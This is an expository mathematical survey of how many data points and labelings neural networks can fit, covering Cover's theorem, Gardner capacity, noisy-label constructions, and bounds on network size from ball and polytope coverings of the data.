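A real-valued weight can hold infinitely many bits, so counting bits does not limit how many labelings an idealized network can fit. The Sauer–Shelah lemma from learning theory does give a limit. An architecture of VC dimension $V$ can produce at most $\sum_{i=0}^{V}\binom{N}{i}$ labelings of any $N$ points. This bound is half of all labelings at $N=2V+1$, and the fraction falls exponentially as $N$ grows further. For $V=1{,}000$ and 3,000 points, it is at most $2^{-245}$. Beyond about twice the VC dimension, most labelings are therefore out of reach even with unlimited precision.

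### Fewer parameters, longer weights

The network of Vardi and colleagues reads labels out of the digits of its weights, and the count explains why those weights must be so long. In a fixed architecture, $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each hold $Pb$ bits in total, and the network can fit every labeling of $N$ points only if $Pb\ge N$. With $N^{1-\epsilon}$ parameters, each parameter therefore needs at least $N^\epsilon$ bits.

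For the $2^{20}$ images, $\epsilon=1/4$ gives 32,768 parameters of 32 bits each, and $\epsilon=1/2$ gives 1,024 parameters of 1,024 bits each. Longer weights cannot reduce the number of parameters below order $\sqrt N$, because the lower bound from VC dimension holds for weights of any length.

Vardi and colleagues count only nonzero weights, but a network can also store information in the choice of which weights are nonzero. Their proof therefore also counts the bits needed to identify the two neurons that each weight connects, about 20 bits per weight in a network of 1,000 neurons. This is a moderate addition to 32-bit weights, but a sparse network with one-bit weights could store most of its information in which neurons are connected.

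Up to logarithmic factors, parameters can be exchanged for bits per weight anywhere between the two extremes. To build a network with weights of about $b$ bits, Vardi and colleagues split the dataset into groups and fit each with a small network, as they do to limit the depth. Here each group has $b^2$ points, and the small networks are chained together instead of placed side by side, each adding its output to a running total. The whole chain has about $N/b$ parameters. For the images and $b=32$, it would have 1,024 small networks, each fitting 1,024 images.

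The logarithmic factors are large here. Storing a 55-bit position and a one-bit label for every image takes about 59 million bits, while the counting bound is 1.05 million.

### Cover's theorem

For a single threshold neuron, the number of possible labelings has an exact formula, which Thomas Cover published in 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, already contains it, and traces the proof to the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Take a neuron without a bias, which outputs 1 on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and $N$ points in $d$ dimensions such that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The neuron can produce exactly

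$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

labelings. A bias counts as one more weight, so for a neuron with a bias $d+1$ replaces $d$.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Suppose a neuron can produce some labeling of the first $N$ points, and a new point arrives. If one of the hyperplanes that produce the labeling passes through the new point, then a slight tilt puts the point on either side, and the labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labelings that extend in two ways is $C(N,d-1)$. Hence

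$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1),$$

which is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and the formula follows.

In 10 dimensions, the neuron can produce every labeling of up to 10 points, because the sum then includes a whole row of Pascal's triangle. For 20 points, the row has 20 entries and is symmetric, and the sum includes only the first ten. The neuron can therefore produce exactly half of the labelings, 524,288 out of 1,048,576.

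| Points in 10 dimensions | Share of labelings a neuron can produce |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The formula depends only on the number of points and the number of dimensions. Twenty points in two tight clusters and twenty points scattered at random both allow 524,288 labelings, as long as both sets are in general position. The placement then affects only which labelings are possible. Points with special alignments allow fewer, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes, so general position gives the maximum number.

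The drop becomes steeper as the dimension grows. A neuron without a bias has 784 weights for the images, and it can fit half of all labelings of 1,568 points. It can fit more than 99.99% of labelings with 10% fewer points, and less than 0.01% with 10% more. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that for any placement of more than $(2+\varepsilon)d$ points, the probability that a neuron can produce a random labeling is exponentially small in $d$.

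Cover also imagined that points arrive one after another, each with a coin-flip label, until no hyperplane separates the two classes. The number of points the neuron can separate has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get $d$ heads. Its mean is $2d$, and Cover concluded that the neuron's natural capacity is two random points per weight.

The theorem also applies to larger networks in which only the output neuron learns. The last hidden layer's output vectors replace the original points, and the number of neurons in that layer replaces $d$. If that layer has 5,000 neurons and its output vectors for 10,000 points are in general position, the output neuron can produce half of the possible labelings of those points. When the hidden layers also learn, the number of labelings no longer has a simple exact formula.

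General position describes real data poorly, because real data tend to lie near low-dimensional sets. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to such sets. It defines the capacity of a neuron on a set as the largest $N$ such that, for almost every choice of $N$ points from the set, the neuron can produce at least half of the labelings. This capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any non-negligible piece of the set. If the points have 784 coordinates of which only ten are nonzero, the capacity is 20 instead of 1,568, because all the points might have their nonzero values in the same ten coordinates. The capacity can be much larger on a curved set, even a one-dimensional one, if every short piece of the set spans many dimensions.

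Low-dimensional data make arbitrary labels no easier for a neuron to fit, and can make them harder, since there are fewer directions in which to separate the points. The low-dimensional structure helps only if the labels follow it.

### Exact capacities for random data

Cover counted labelings, whereas the physicist Elizabeth Gardner, in the late 1980s, measured the set of weights that fit one random dataset. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) explains that the "Gardner volume" is the fraction of all weight vectors of a fixed length that classify every point correctly. Each new point cuts off part of this set, and the capacity is the number of points per weight at which none of the set remains.

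Gardner's method also covers a stricter condition, in which every point must lie at least a distance $\kappa$ from the hyperplane, on the correct side. For points whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the capacity per weight is

$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}(z+\kappa)^2e^{-z^2/2}\,dz\right)^{-1}.$$

At $\kappa=0$ the formula gives 2 points per weight, matching Cover's result. At $\kappa=1$ it gives about 0.52, so a neuron with 784 weights can fit about 407 random points instead of 1,568. Gardner derived the formula with a non-rigorous method from physics, but mathematicians have since proved it for $\kappa\ge0$, as *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) recounts.

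If every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, each weight holds one bit and the counting bound applies directly. A neuron with $d$ such weights cannot fit typical random labels on more than about $d$ points. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard conjectured in 1989 that its actual capacity is about 0.833 points per weight. *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proves that the capacity is at most the conjectured value, provided that a certain explicit function has its maximum at a particular point. Jian Ding and Nike Sun had already proved the matching lower bound under a similar condition. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) proves an upper bound of 0.847 without any such condition.

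One-bit weights thus reach about 83% of the counting limit. Each random point rules out half of the weight settings on average, so the mean number of settings that fit $N$ points is $2^{d-N}$, which stays above 1 until $N=d$. Between $0.833d$ and $d$, however, a typical dataset has no solutions, and the mean stays above 1 only because a few unusual datasets have a great many.

For networks that learn their hidden layer, exact results are much harder to get. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) calculate the interpolation threshold for networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs. The training inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the labels are the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same kind plus random noise. These labels are real numbers, so each training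 point imposes one equation on the "student" network fitting them.

The student's output depends on its weights only through a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix, which has about $d^2/2$ distinct entries. When both networks have at least $d$ hidden neurons and the noise is very weak, the student can fit $d^2/2$ points, one for each distinct entry. For $d=784$ that is about 307,000 points. If the teacher instead has only $0.3d$ neurons, a student of the same width can fit $0.255d^2$ points, or about 157,000. Widening the student to $0.65d$ neurons raises this to $0.3775d^2$, or about 232,000, and adding more neurons makes no difference. The student adds up squares, so its matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues at any width.

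With stronger noise, the threshold also depends on the noise level and the teacher's weights. For students with at least $d$ neurons, more noise can lower the threshold but not raise it, because the average of the teacher's matrix and any student matrix that fits the noisy labels also fits the labels with the noise halved. Martin and colleagues derive their formulas using approximations from statistical physics and do not prove them, but simulations of gradient descent closely match their predictions.

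### Labels from a rule, with some mistakes

Far fewer labelings are possible when the labels must follow a rule. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) extends Cover's method to datasets in which groups of similar points must share a label. If 1,000 images consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies, only $2^{100}$ labelings give every image in a group the same label, and the counting bound falls from 1,000 bits to 100.

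Real labels usually combine a rule with some mistakes. Suppose that a small teacher network assigned labels to $N=10{,}000$ points and that someone then flipped 1% of them. To specify the labels, one has to describe the teacher and say which 100 labels are wrong. There are $\binom{10{,}000}{100}$ possible sets of 100 points, which is about $2^{803}$. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the labels is wrong, the number of bits is close to $N\cdot H(p)$, where

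$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy. For $p=1\%$ this gives about 808 bits, compared with 10,000 for arbitrary labels. The cost of the mistakes cannot be much lower, since a network that holds 700 bits can fit at most one in $2^{103}$ of the possible sets of mistakes.

A description of 808 bits is not yet a network that fits the data. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove that networks can come close to this number when $N$ is large. Their inputs are strings of $d$ bits, and their networks consist of threshold neurons with weights of 0 or 1, so the number of weights is roughly the number of bits. Given a teacher network and a dataset in which no point appears with both labels, they construct a network that fits all the labels, mistakes included, with

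$$\text{(teacher's weights)}+N\cdot H(p)+\text{(smaller terms)}$$

weights, where $p$ is the fraction of training labels that differ from the teacher's. One part of this network copies the teacher. Another part outputs 1 exactly at the training points with flipped labels. Two final layers then reverse the teacher's answer wherever the second part outputs 1.

The hard part is recognizing the flipped points. Listing the 100 points by their positions in the dataset would take about 13 bits each, or 1,300 bits in total, and the network would also have to recognize the points themselves. Harel and colleagues could not use the bit-extraction networks of Vardi and colleagues because those networks store every point's position.

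Harel and colleagues instead use a table with one entry for every possible input. If each entry is set to 1 at random with probability $p$, the table agrees with the mistakes at all $N$ training points with probability $2^{-N\cdot H(p)}$. A list of somewhat more than $2^{N\cdot H(p)}$ such tables therefore very likely contains one that matches, and its position in the list takes about $N\cdot H(p)$ bits to specify. A small network could not store these tables, so the construction uses a "hitting set generator", a tool from the theory of pseudorandomness that can compute any entry of a suitable table from a short seed stored in the network's weights. At inputs outside the training set, the table contains whatever the generator produces.

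The lower-order terms are large for 10,000 points. One grows like $d^2\log N$, which is about 8 million for black-and-white images of 784 pixels, ignoring constants. Harel and colleagues show that this term is nearly unavoidable for their type of network. Another grows like $(N\cdot H(p))^{3/4}$ times a power of $\log N$ and the number of neurons in the teacher. The figure of 808 bits therefore measures the information in the mistakes, and networks of this type approach it only when there are many more points than $d^2\log N$.

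Harel and colleagues use the construction to study how the smallest network that fits noisy labels performs on new data. They assume a fixed depth of at least 16 and label mistakes that are independent of the inputs. For large training sets, this network's error on new points with equally noisy labels is close to $2p(1-p)$, while the teacher's error is $p$.

| Labels flipped | Extra bits for 10,000 points | Error of the smallest network on new noisy data |
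|---|---|---|
| 1% | 808 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2,864 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 4,690 | 18% |
| 25% | 8,113 | 37.5% |

The error rate is $2p(1-p)$, as if the network's output differed from the teacher's on a fraction $p$ of new points, independently of the mistakes in their labels. The output is then wrong when either it differs from the teacher's or the label is mistaken, but not both. The same rate holds for much larger networks with weights drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data, provided the number of neurons is small compared with $N$.

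## A size bound built from the geometry of the given data

The counting bound shows that a small network can fit a large dataset only if the labels belong to a tiny minority of all labelings, but it doesn't identify that minority. In many real datasets, nearby points mostly share a label. In *Memorization With Neural Nets*, Dirksen and colleagues use this kind of structure to bound the size of a network that fits the data. They cover each class with balls separated from the other class. The size of their network depends on how many balls they need, how close balls of opposite classes are, and how spread out the points inside a ball are, but not on the number of points.

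The proof is an algorithm that computes the weights of a network from the data. It handles two classes, called minus and plus here, with all points within distance $R$ of the origin. For more than two classes, the algorithm treats each class in turn against all the others.

### Covering each class with balls

A mutual covering is a set of balls for each class. Each ball is centered at a data point of its class, and every data point lies in at least one ball of its class. Balls of the same class may overlap. The mutual covering numbers $M^-$ and $M^+$ are the numbers of balls for the two classes.

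The permitted radius of a ball depends on the distance $D$ from its center to the nearest center of the other class:

$$r\le\kappa\,\frac{D}{\sqrt{\log(eR/D)}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ has no stated value but is small enough that balls of opposite classes can't touch, and the logarithm is natural. The square root changes slowly with $D$. With $R=1$, the largest permitted radius is $0.77\kappa D$ at $D=0.5$ and $0.42\kappa D$ at $D=0.01$. A ball's radius can therefore be roughly a fixed fraction of its distance from the other class, so balls must be small near the boundary between the classes but can be large far from it.

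Suppose the plus class fills the interval from 0.01 to 1 on a line, and the minus class fills the interval from $-1$ to $-0.01$. Let each ball's radius be a quarter of its center's distance from 0. A ball centered at $x$ covers everything from $0.75x$ to $1.25x$, so each ball reaches 5/3 times as far from 0 as the one before, and ten balls cover the plus class. Their radii grow from 0.0033 for the ball nearest 0 to 0.2 for the farthest. If all the balls had to have the same radius, none could be larger than the smallest of these ten, and covering the class would take about 150.

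Finding the smallest covering is hard in general. The closely related class cover problem is to find the fewest balls that are centered at points of one class, cover that whole class and contain no point of the other. *Approximability of (Simultaneous) Class Cover for Boxes* (2021) recounts that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for every case is unlikely to exist. A fast algorithm can come within a factor of $1+\ln n$ of the minimum for $n$ points, which is about 11 for 20,000 points. Dirksen and colleagues don't have to solve this problem, because their algorithm never computes a covering and uses one only in its proof. The bound holds for every covering that meets the conditions, including the smallest.

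### How spread out the points in a ball are

Two balls with the same radius can hold very different sets of points. One set might lie along a short line segment, while the other extends in hundreds of directions. The bound measures this with the Gaussian mean width of a set $A$,

$$w(A)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{x\in A}|g\cdot x|,$$

where $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In words, pick a random direction, measure how far the set extends along it, and average over all directions. The vector $g$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$, which sets the scale.

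A single point at distance $r$ from the origin has a mean width of about $0.8r$. A solid ball of radius $r$ in a $k$-dimensional subspace has a mean width of about $r\sqrt k$, regardless of how many coordinates the points have. Images of 784 pixels that lie in a five-dimensional subspace therefore have a mean width of at most about $r\sqrt5$, even if the subspace is unknown. For points with at most $s$ nonzero coordinates, the mean width is of order $r\sqrt{s\log(ed/s)}$. With the constant set to 1, images with 50 bright pixels out of 784 have a mean width of about $14r$, compared with $28r$ for a solid ball in all 784 dimensions. For any $m$ points within distance $r$ of the origin, the mean width is at most of order $r\sqrt{\log m}$.

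The bound uses the quantity

$$\omega=\max\frac{w(\text{points of the ball, measured from its center})^2}{D^3},$$

where the maximum runs over all balls of both classes. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between two centers of opposite classes. For data in a $k$-dimensional subspace, $\omega$ is at most of order $k/\delta$, because each ball's radius is less than $D$.

### The algorithm

The network has two hidden layers of threshold neurons. To build the first, the algorithm repeatedly draws a weight vector $w$ with independent normal entries and a bias $b$ uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least of order $R$, and adds the neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ to the layer. It stops when, for every pair of a minus point and a plus point, some neuron outputs 0 for the minus point and 1 for the plus point.

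The biases are necessary because a hyperplane without one passes through the origin and can't separate two points on the same ray starting at the origin. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018), by Dirksen and Shahar Mendelson, gives this as the reason results for hyperplanes through the origin do not extend from the sphere to general sets.

The number of draws follows from the argument that Rajput and colleagues use for their first layer. A random hyperplane separates two points at distance $\delta$ with probability at least of order $\delta/\lambda$. If the minus class has $N^-$ points and the plus class $N^+$, then order $(\lambda/\delta)\log(N^-N^+/\eta)$ draws separate all the pairs with probability at least $1-\eta$. With 10,000 points in each class, a distance of $\delta=0.3$ between the classes, $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, this gives about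 77 draws if the constant is 1.

The first layer turns every point into a string of zeros and ones. To build a neuron of the second layer, the algorithm picks a minus point $x_*$ at random and looks at the positions where the string of $x_*$ has a 0. For any other point, it counts the ones in these positions. Suppose the first layer has six neurons and the string of $x_*$ is 010010, with zeros at positions 1, 3, 4 and 6:

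| Point | String | Ones at positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_*$ (minus) | 010010 | 0 |
| minus | 011010 | 1 |
| minus | 111010 | 2 |
| plus | 100110 | 2 |
| plus | 111001 | 3 |

The smallest count in the plus class is 2, so the new neuron should output 1 exactly when the count is below 2. It has weight $-1$ at the four positions, weight 0 elsewhere, and bias 2. In the example, it outputs 1 for $x_*$ and for the second minus point.

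The algorithm then removes the minus points for which the new neuron outputs 1, picks another at random from those that remain, and builds the next neuron around it. In the example, only the third minus point remains, so one more neuron is enough. When no minus points are left, the output neuron adds up the second layer's outputs and assigns the minus class if the sum is positive.

This network always fits the data. Every minus point makes at least one neuron output 1, because the algorithm removed that point at some stage, and the algorithm sets the biases so that no plus point does. The first loop ends with probability 1. For a fixed input dimension and classes of similar size, the running time grows like $N^2$ up to a logarithmic factor, mainly because the first loop checks every pair. If the user fixes the width of the first layer in advance, the algorithm can skip this check, and the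 running time then depends mainly on the second layer, which takes time of order $M^-N^+$.

The same procedure works with any activation that is 0 for inputs up to 0 and positive for inputs above 0, such as ReLU. Dirksen and colleagues prove their size bound for threshold neurons, which they expect to be the hardest case because these neurons do not pass on the strength of the signal.

### Counting hyperplanes measures distance

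A neuron built around one point covers many others because the count of ones is a measure of distance. It is the number of first-layer hyperplanes that have $x_*$ on their 0 side and the other point $x$ on their 1 side. A hyperplane with weights $w$ passes between the two points if $-b$ lies between $w\cdot x_*$ and $w\cdot x$. Since $b$ is uniform on an interval of length $2\lambda$, this happens with probability

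$$\frac{|w\cdot(x-x_*)|}{2\lambda},$$

as long as both products lie within the interval. Averaged over $w$, the numerator is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|x-x_*\|$. Half of these hyperplanes have $x_*$ on the 0 side, so with $n$ hyperplanes the expected count is about $n\|x-x_*\|/(5\lambda)$.

Apart from random variation, the plus point with the smallest count is therefore the one nearest to $x_*$, and the neuron outputs 1 for points closer to $x_*$ than this plus point. As $n \to \infty$ and then $\lambda \to \infty$, the region where the neuron outputs 1 becomes a ball around $x_*$ whose radius is the distance to the nearest plus point. $\lambda$ must be large because the formula for the probability fails when $w\cdot x$ falls outside the interval.

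With finitely many hyperplanes, the edge of the ball is irregular. For 10,000 hyperplanes and $\lambda=10$, the expected count is 100 for a point at distance 0.5 and 80 for a point at distance 0.4, and both counts vary by about 10 between draws of the layer. Using more hyperplanes reduces the relative variation. Dirksen, Mendelson and Stollenwerk (2022), in *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations*, worked out how many hyperplanes are needed for the fraction separating any two points of a set to match their distance up to a given error.

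With a wide first layer, the second layer is a random solution to the class cover problem. The algorithm picks a point, removes every point in its ball, and repeats this with one of the remaining points. Dirksen and colleagues extend the method to convolutional networks in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, where they use the size of this layer as a rough estimate of the mutual covering number, which is hard to compute directly.

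### The theorem

Suppose that there is a mutual covering whose radii meet the condition above. With high probability, the algorithm then produces a network that fits the data with

$$O\!\left(M^-+\frac R\delta\log(2M^-M^+)+R\,\omega\right)$$

neurons and

$$O\!\left((d+M^-)\left(\frac R\delta\log(2M^-M^+)+R\,\omega\right)\right)$$

parameters. The term $M^-$ is the size of the second layer, and the other two terms are the width of the first. In this statement the first layer has a fixed width of that order and $\lambda$ is of order $R$.

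The bound treats the two classes differently because the second layer needs neurons only for the minus class. With 10 balls in one class, 100,000 in the other and $R/\delta=10$, the first two terms come to about 155 if $M^-=10$ and about 100,145 if $M^-=100{,}000$. Either class can serve as the minus class, so it makes sense to choose the one with fewer balls.

The proof has to show that a neuron built around any minus point outputs 1 on the whole ball that contains this point. The limiting shape in the previous subsection isn't enough to prove this, because the first layer has finite width. Dirksen and colleagues therefore show that two conditions hold at once with high probability if the first layer is wide enough.

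One condition is that, for every pair of centers of opposite classes, the number of hyperplanes between them must be at least a fixed multiple of $nD/\lambda$, where $D$ is now the distance between the two centers. Call this number $T$. There are only $M^-M^+$ such pairs, however many points the balls contain, so by the same reasoning as for the pairs of points above, on the order of $(\lambda/\delta)\log(2M^-M^+)$ hyperplanes are enough.

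The other condition is that the string of each point in a ball must differ from that of the ball's center in only a small fraction of the $T$ positions. Checking the points one by one would bring the logarithm of $N$ back into the bound. A theorem from the 2018 paper by Dirksen and Mendelson avoids this by covering all points of a ball at once, with a bound that depends on the ball's mean width instead of the number of points. The theorem requires order $\lambda\omega$ additional hyperplanes and introduces the logarithm in the condition on the radii.

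The rest is arithmetic. Two minus points in the same ball both have strings close to that of the center, so the count between them is at most $T/6$. Between the chosen minus point and any plus point, the count is at least

$$T-\frac{T}{12}-\frac{T}{4}=\frac{2T}{3}.$$

The two subtracted terms account for the distances of the minus point and the plus point from the centers of their balls. The neuron's bias is the smallest count over the plus points, which is at least $2T/3$, so the neuron outputs 1 on the whole ball. Each neuron therefore clears at least one ball of the covering, and the next point must come from a ball not yet cleared. No points are left after at most $M^-$ neurons.

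### Two clusters

Take two classes that each lie in a ball of radius 0.1 around one of their own points, with the two centers 0.5 apart and all points within distance 1 of the origin. The points have 784 coordinates but lie in a 5-dimensional subspace. One ball covers each class, so $M^-=M^+=1$ and $\delta=0.5$. The squared mean width is about $0.1^2\cdot5=0.05$, so $\omega=0.05/0.5^3=0.4$. With all the constants set to 1, the theorem gives

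$$1+\frac{1}{0.5}\ln 2+0.4\approx2.8$$

neurons, whether each class has 100 points or 100 million.

The same theorem applies to the covering that gives every point its own ball of radius 0. This covering exists for any dataset and any labels. With 10,000 points in each class, $M^-=M^+=10{,}000$, $\omega=0$, and $\delta$ falls to 0.3, the gap between the clusters. The resulting bound is about 10,064 neurons, and it grows with the number of points.

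| Data | Covering | $M^-$ | $\frac R\delta\log(2M^-M^+)$ | $R\omega$ | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, 5 dimensions | one ball per class | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| The same, 10,000 points per class | one ball per point | 10,000 | 63.7 | 0 | 10,064 |
| Clusters and the distance between them ten times smaller | one ball per class | 1 | 13.9 | 4 | 18.9 |
| Clusters solid in all 784 dimensions | one ball per class | 1 | 1.4 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

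The last row allows clusters with any number of points. If each cluster has only 10,000 points, the logarithm of that number limits its mean width, and this reduces the term $R\omega$ from 62.7 to about 0.7.

The parameter count does depend on the number of coordinates, because each first-layer neuron has one weight per coordinate. With constants set to 1, the count is about 1,400 for the first row and 687,000 for the second.

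The figure of 2.8 can't be taken as a network size because the theorem's constants are unstated. If they were 100, the theorem would give 280 neurons for any number of points. The condition on the radii, which contains another unknown constant $\kappa$, allows a ball of radius 0.1 at a distance of 0.5 only if $\kappa$ is at least 0.26. If $\kappa$ is smaller, each cluster needs several balls, but their number still does not grow with the number of points. The smallest network for these clusters is a single threshold neuron, since a hyperplane separates them.

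### Why this bound can leave out N

No bound on memorization capacity can be independent of $N$, because a network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, which its capacity cannot exceed. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $P$ parameters and $U$ neurons is at most of order $PU$. The dependence on $N$ remains even for low-dimensional data, since the lower bound of Yang and Yang holds for points on a line.

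The bound of Dirksen and colleagues applies to the given labels, not to every labeling of the points. If the labels in the two clusters were replaced by coin flips, most points would have a point of the other class nearby, a typical ball could hold only one or two points, and $M^-$ would rise into the thousands. With the original labels, new points fall in balls that already exist. The VC dimension still limits how many labelings a network of this size can fit, but the network has to fit only one.

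Dirksen and colleagues extend the bound to infinite sets. They prove that if two infinite classes have a mutual covering that meets the conditions, some network of the same size classifies every point of both correctly. They apply the algorithm to the centers alone, but set each bias in the second layer using all the plus points. This produces a suitable network with positive probability, so one exists. For the clusters, a single network fits both solid balls and therefore any sample from them, so the size of the smallest network that fits the sample stays bounded as the sample grows.

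Such a covering exists only if the classes are a positive distance apart. When classes touch or overlap, $\delta$ shrinks and the covering numbers grow as more points are added.

### When the bound is much too large

One wrong label can raise the bound sharply. In the two-cluster example, suppose we flip the label of one point inside the minus cluster whose nearest neighbor is 0.01 away. The flipped point is now a plus point and needs its own ball. If a ball's radius can be at most a quarter of its distance from the other class, the ball that covers the neighbor must have its center within 0.0134 of the flipped point. $R/\delta$ is then at least 75, and the middle term of the bound rises from 1.4 to more than 150. The smallest network that fits the data grows much less, because two parallel neurons can isolate any single point with a thin slab, as in Baum's construction. Three hidden neurons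 are therefore enough for the clusters and the flipped point together. Dirksen and colleagues name robustness to noise as a goal for later work.

A long boundary also requires many balls. Suppose two solid $k$-dimensional blocks of side 1 face each other across a flat gap of width 0.01. The balls along the gap have radii of order 0.01, so covering the $(k-1)$-dimensional surface there takes on the order of $100^{k-1}$ balls. That is about 10,000 for $k=3$ and 100 million for $k=5$, even though one hyperplane separates the blocks. If the data are a finite sample from the blocks, the number of balls is at most the number of points, but it can come close to that limit. Points on two close parallel lines can require one ball each.

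Dirksen and colleagues prove that a better analysis of the same algorithm could not reduce the dependence on $M^-$. As a point moves away from $x_*$ in a straight line, any hyperplane that has come between the two stays between them, so the count never falls. If a plus point lies between $x_*$ and another minus point, the count at the minus point is at least as high as at the plus point, so the neuron, which outputs 0 at the plus point, also outputs 0 at the minus point. On a line where groups of minus and plus points alternate, every minus group therefore needs its own neuron, whichever hyperplanes the algorithm draws. The argument also applies to ReLU neurons.

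For the 1,025 points on a line with alternating labels, the algorithm builds 512 neurons in the second layer if the minus class is the smaller one, with 512 points. Telgarsky's folding network fits the same labels with at most 40 ReLU neurons in total, so the linear dependence on $M^-$ comes from the method rather than from what fitting the data requires.

In the worst case, with one ball per point, the method also requires a larger network than the best capacity bounds for threshold networks. With $2^{20}$ images of 784 pixels split evenly between the classes, $R=1$, $\delta=1/64$ and all constants set to 1, the bound gives about 526,000 neurons and 908 million parameters. Rajput and colleagues' result gives about 1,100 neurons and 1.1 million parameters if we also ignore its logarithmic factors. Dirksen and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave open whether a modified method could close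 it.

### Networks with random weights

The mutual covering comes from *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, where Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) studied when a network with purely random weights makes two classes linearly separable, so that only the output neuron needs training. They proved that two sufficiently wide random ReLU layers are enough for any two bounded classes at a positive distance. Their covering condition is stricter near the boundary, because the permitted radius shrinks like $D^2$ instead of roughly like $D$. At a distance of 0.01, with all constants set to 1, the permitted radius is 0.0001 instead of 0.0042.

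In their proof, the first random layer serves the same purpose as in the later algorithm, and its width grows only with the logarithm of the number of balls. After this layer, each minus ball can be separated from the whole plus class by a hyperplane. But the second layer is also random, so it contains such hyperplanes only by chance. The probability that a random hyperplane works is exponentially small in the squared mean width of the sets, so the layer must be correspondingly wide. For finite datasets, its width grows like a power of the number of plus points, with an exponent that is polynomial in $1/\delta$. The later algorithm avoids the need for such a wide layer by computing the hyperplanes from the data.

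Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, showed that one random ReLU layer can make two classes linearly separable if it is wide enough. One of their bounds has explicit constants, so we can calculate it for the two clusters. With 10,000 points in each class, five input dimensions, a gap of 0.3 and a failure probability of 1%, the bound guarantees separation at a width of about 2.6 trillion neurons. This width grows exponentially with the input dimension. A second version of the theorem replaces the dimension with a quantity based on the mean width, which helps when the dimension is very high. In the cluster example this quantity would be above 126,000 with its constant set to 1, so the first version gives a far smaller width.

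Exponential growth is not inevitable when the classes have a suitable structure. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, studied two classes that fill two $r$-dimensional subspaces which meet only at the origin. They proved that one random layer whose neurons square their totals makes the classes linearly separable, apart from the origin itself, with a width of order

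$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta}\,\log\frac r\eta,$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the subspaces and $\eta$ the failure probability. On the same data, they note, the widths in the two earlier results grow exponentially with $r$. In experiments, ReLU layers needed widths that grew with $r$ in a similar way to those of the squaring layers.

A mutual covering cannot describe these two classes because they come arbitrarily close to each other near the origin, so no positive $\delta$ exists. A network of moderate width still separates them, because the squares and products of the input coordinates are enough to distinguish the two subspaces.

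## Other ways to measure how hard a dataset is to fit

Balls suit compact clusters but waste neurons on flat boundaries. For example, the two five-dimensional blocks can take about 100 million balls because the boundary between them is flat. Other measures replace the balls with shapes that follow flat boundaries, or count differently.

### Covering a class with polytopes

In *Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset*, Lee, Mammadov and Ye (2024) cover the data with convex polytopes. They define a convex polytope as any convex region bounded by finitely many flat faces, so one side of a hyperplane is a polytope with one face.

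Suppose a polytope with $m$ faces contains every plus point and no minus point. The first hidden layer gets one ReLU neuron per face, which outputs 0 on the inner side of the face and a growing value on the outer side. If $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are these outputs, a single neuron in the second layer computes

$$\sigma\big(1-A(v_1+\dots+v_m)\big).$$

This is 1 inside the polytope, and if the constant $A$ is large enough, it is 0 at every data point outside.

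More complicated classes need several polytopes, some of which cut holes in others. A polytope-basis cover consists of polytopes $P_1,P_2,\dots$ and $Q_1,Q_2,\dots$ such that every plus point lies in more of the $P$s than of the $Q$s, and no minus point does. The output neuron adds the outputs of the second-layer neurons for the $P$s and subtracts those for the $Q$s. Lee and colleagues prove that this network classifies the data correctly, with one first-layer neuron for every face and one second-layer neuron for every polytope. For example, a hexagon with a pentagonal hole takes 11 neurons in the first layer and 2 in the second. The swiss roll, a standard test dataset whose classes spiral through the plane, takes 20 in the first layer and 4 in the second.

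The two blocks need one face and one polytope, so two neurons replace the 100 million balls. A wrong label also increases the network size less than it does with balls. For two clusters with one flipped point, a half-space covers the plus cluster and a thin slab covers the flipped point. This takes three faces and two polytopes, for a total of five neurons.

A solid simplex, the analogue of a triangle, has 785 faces in 784 dimensions, so 1,000 simplices would take up to 785,000 first-layer neurons. Lee and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if the pieces are low-dimensional. For a class made up of 1,000 flat triangles in 784 dimensions, their bound is about 5,600.

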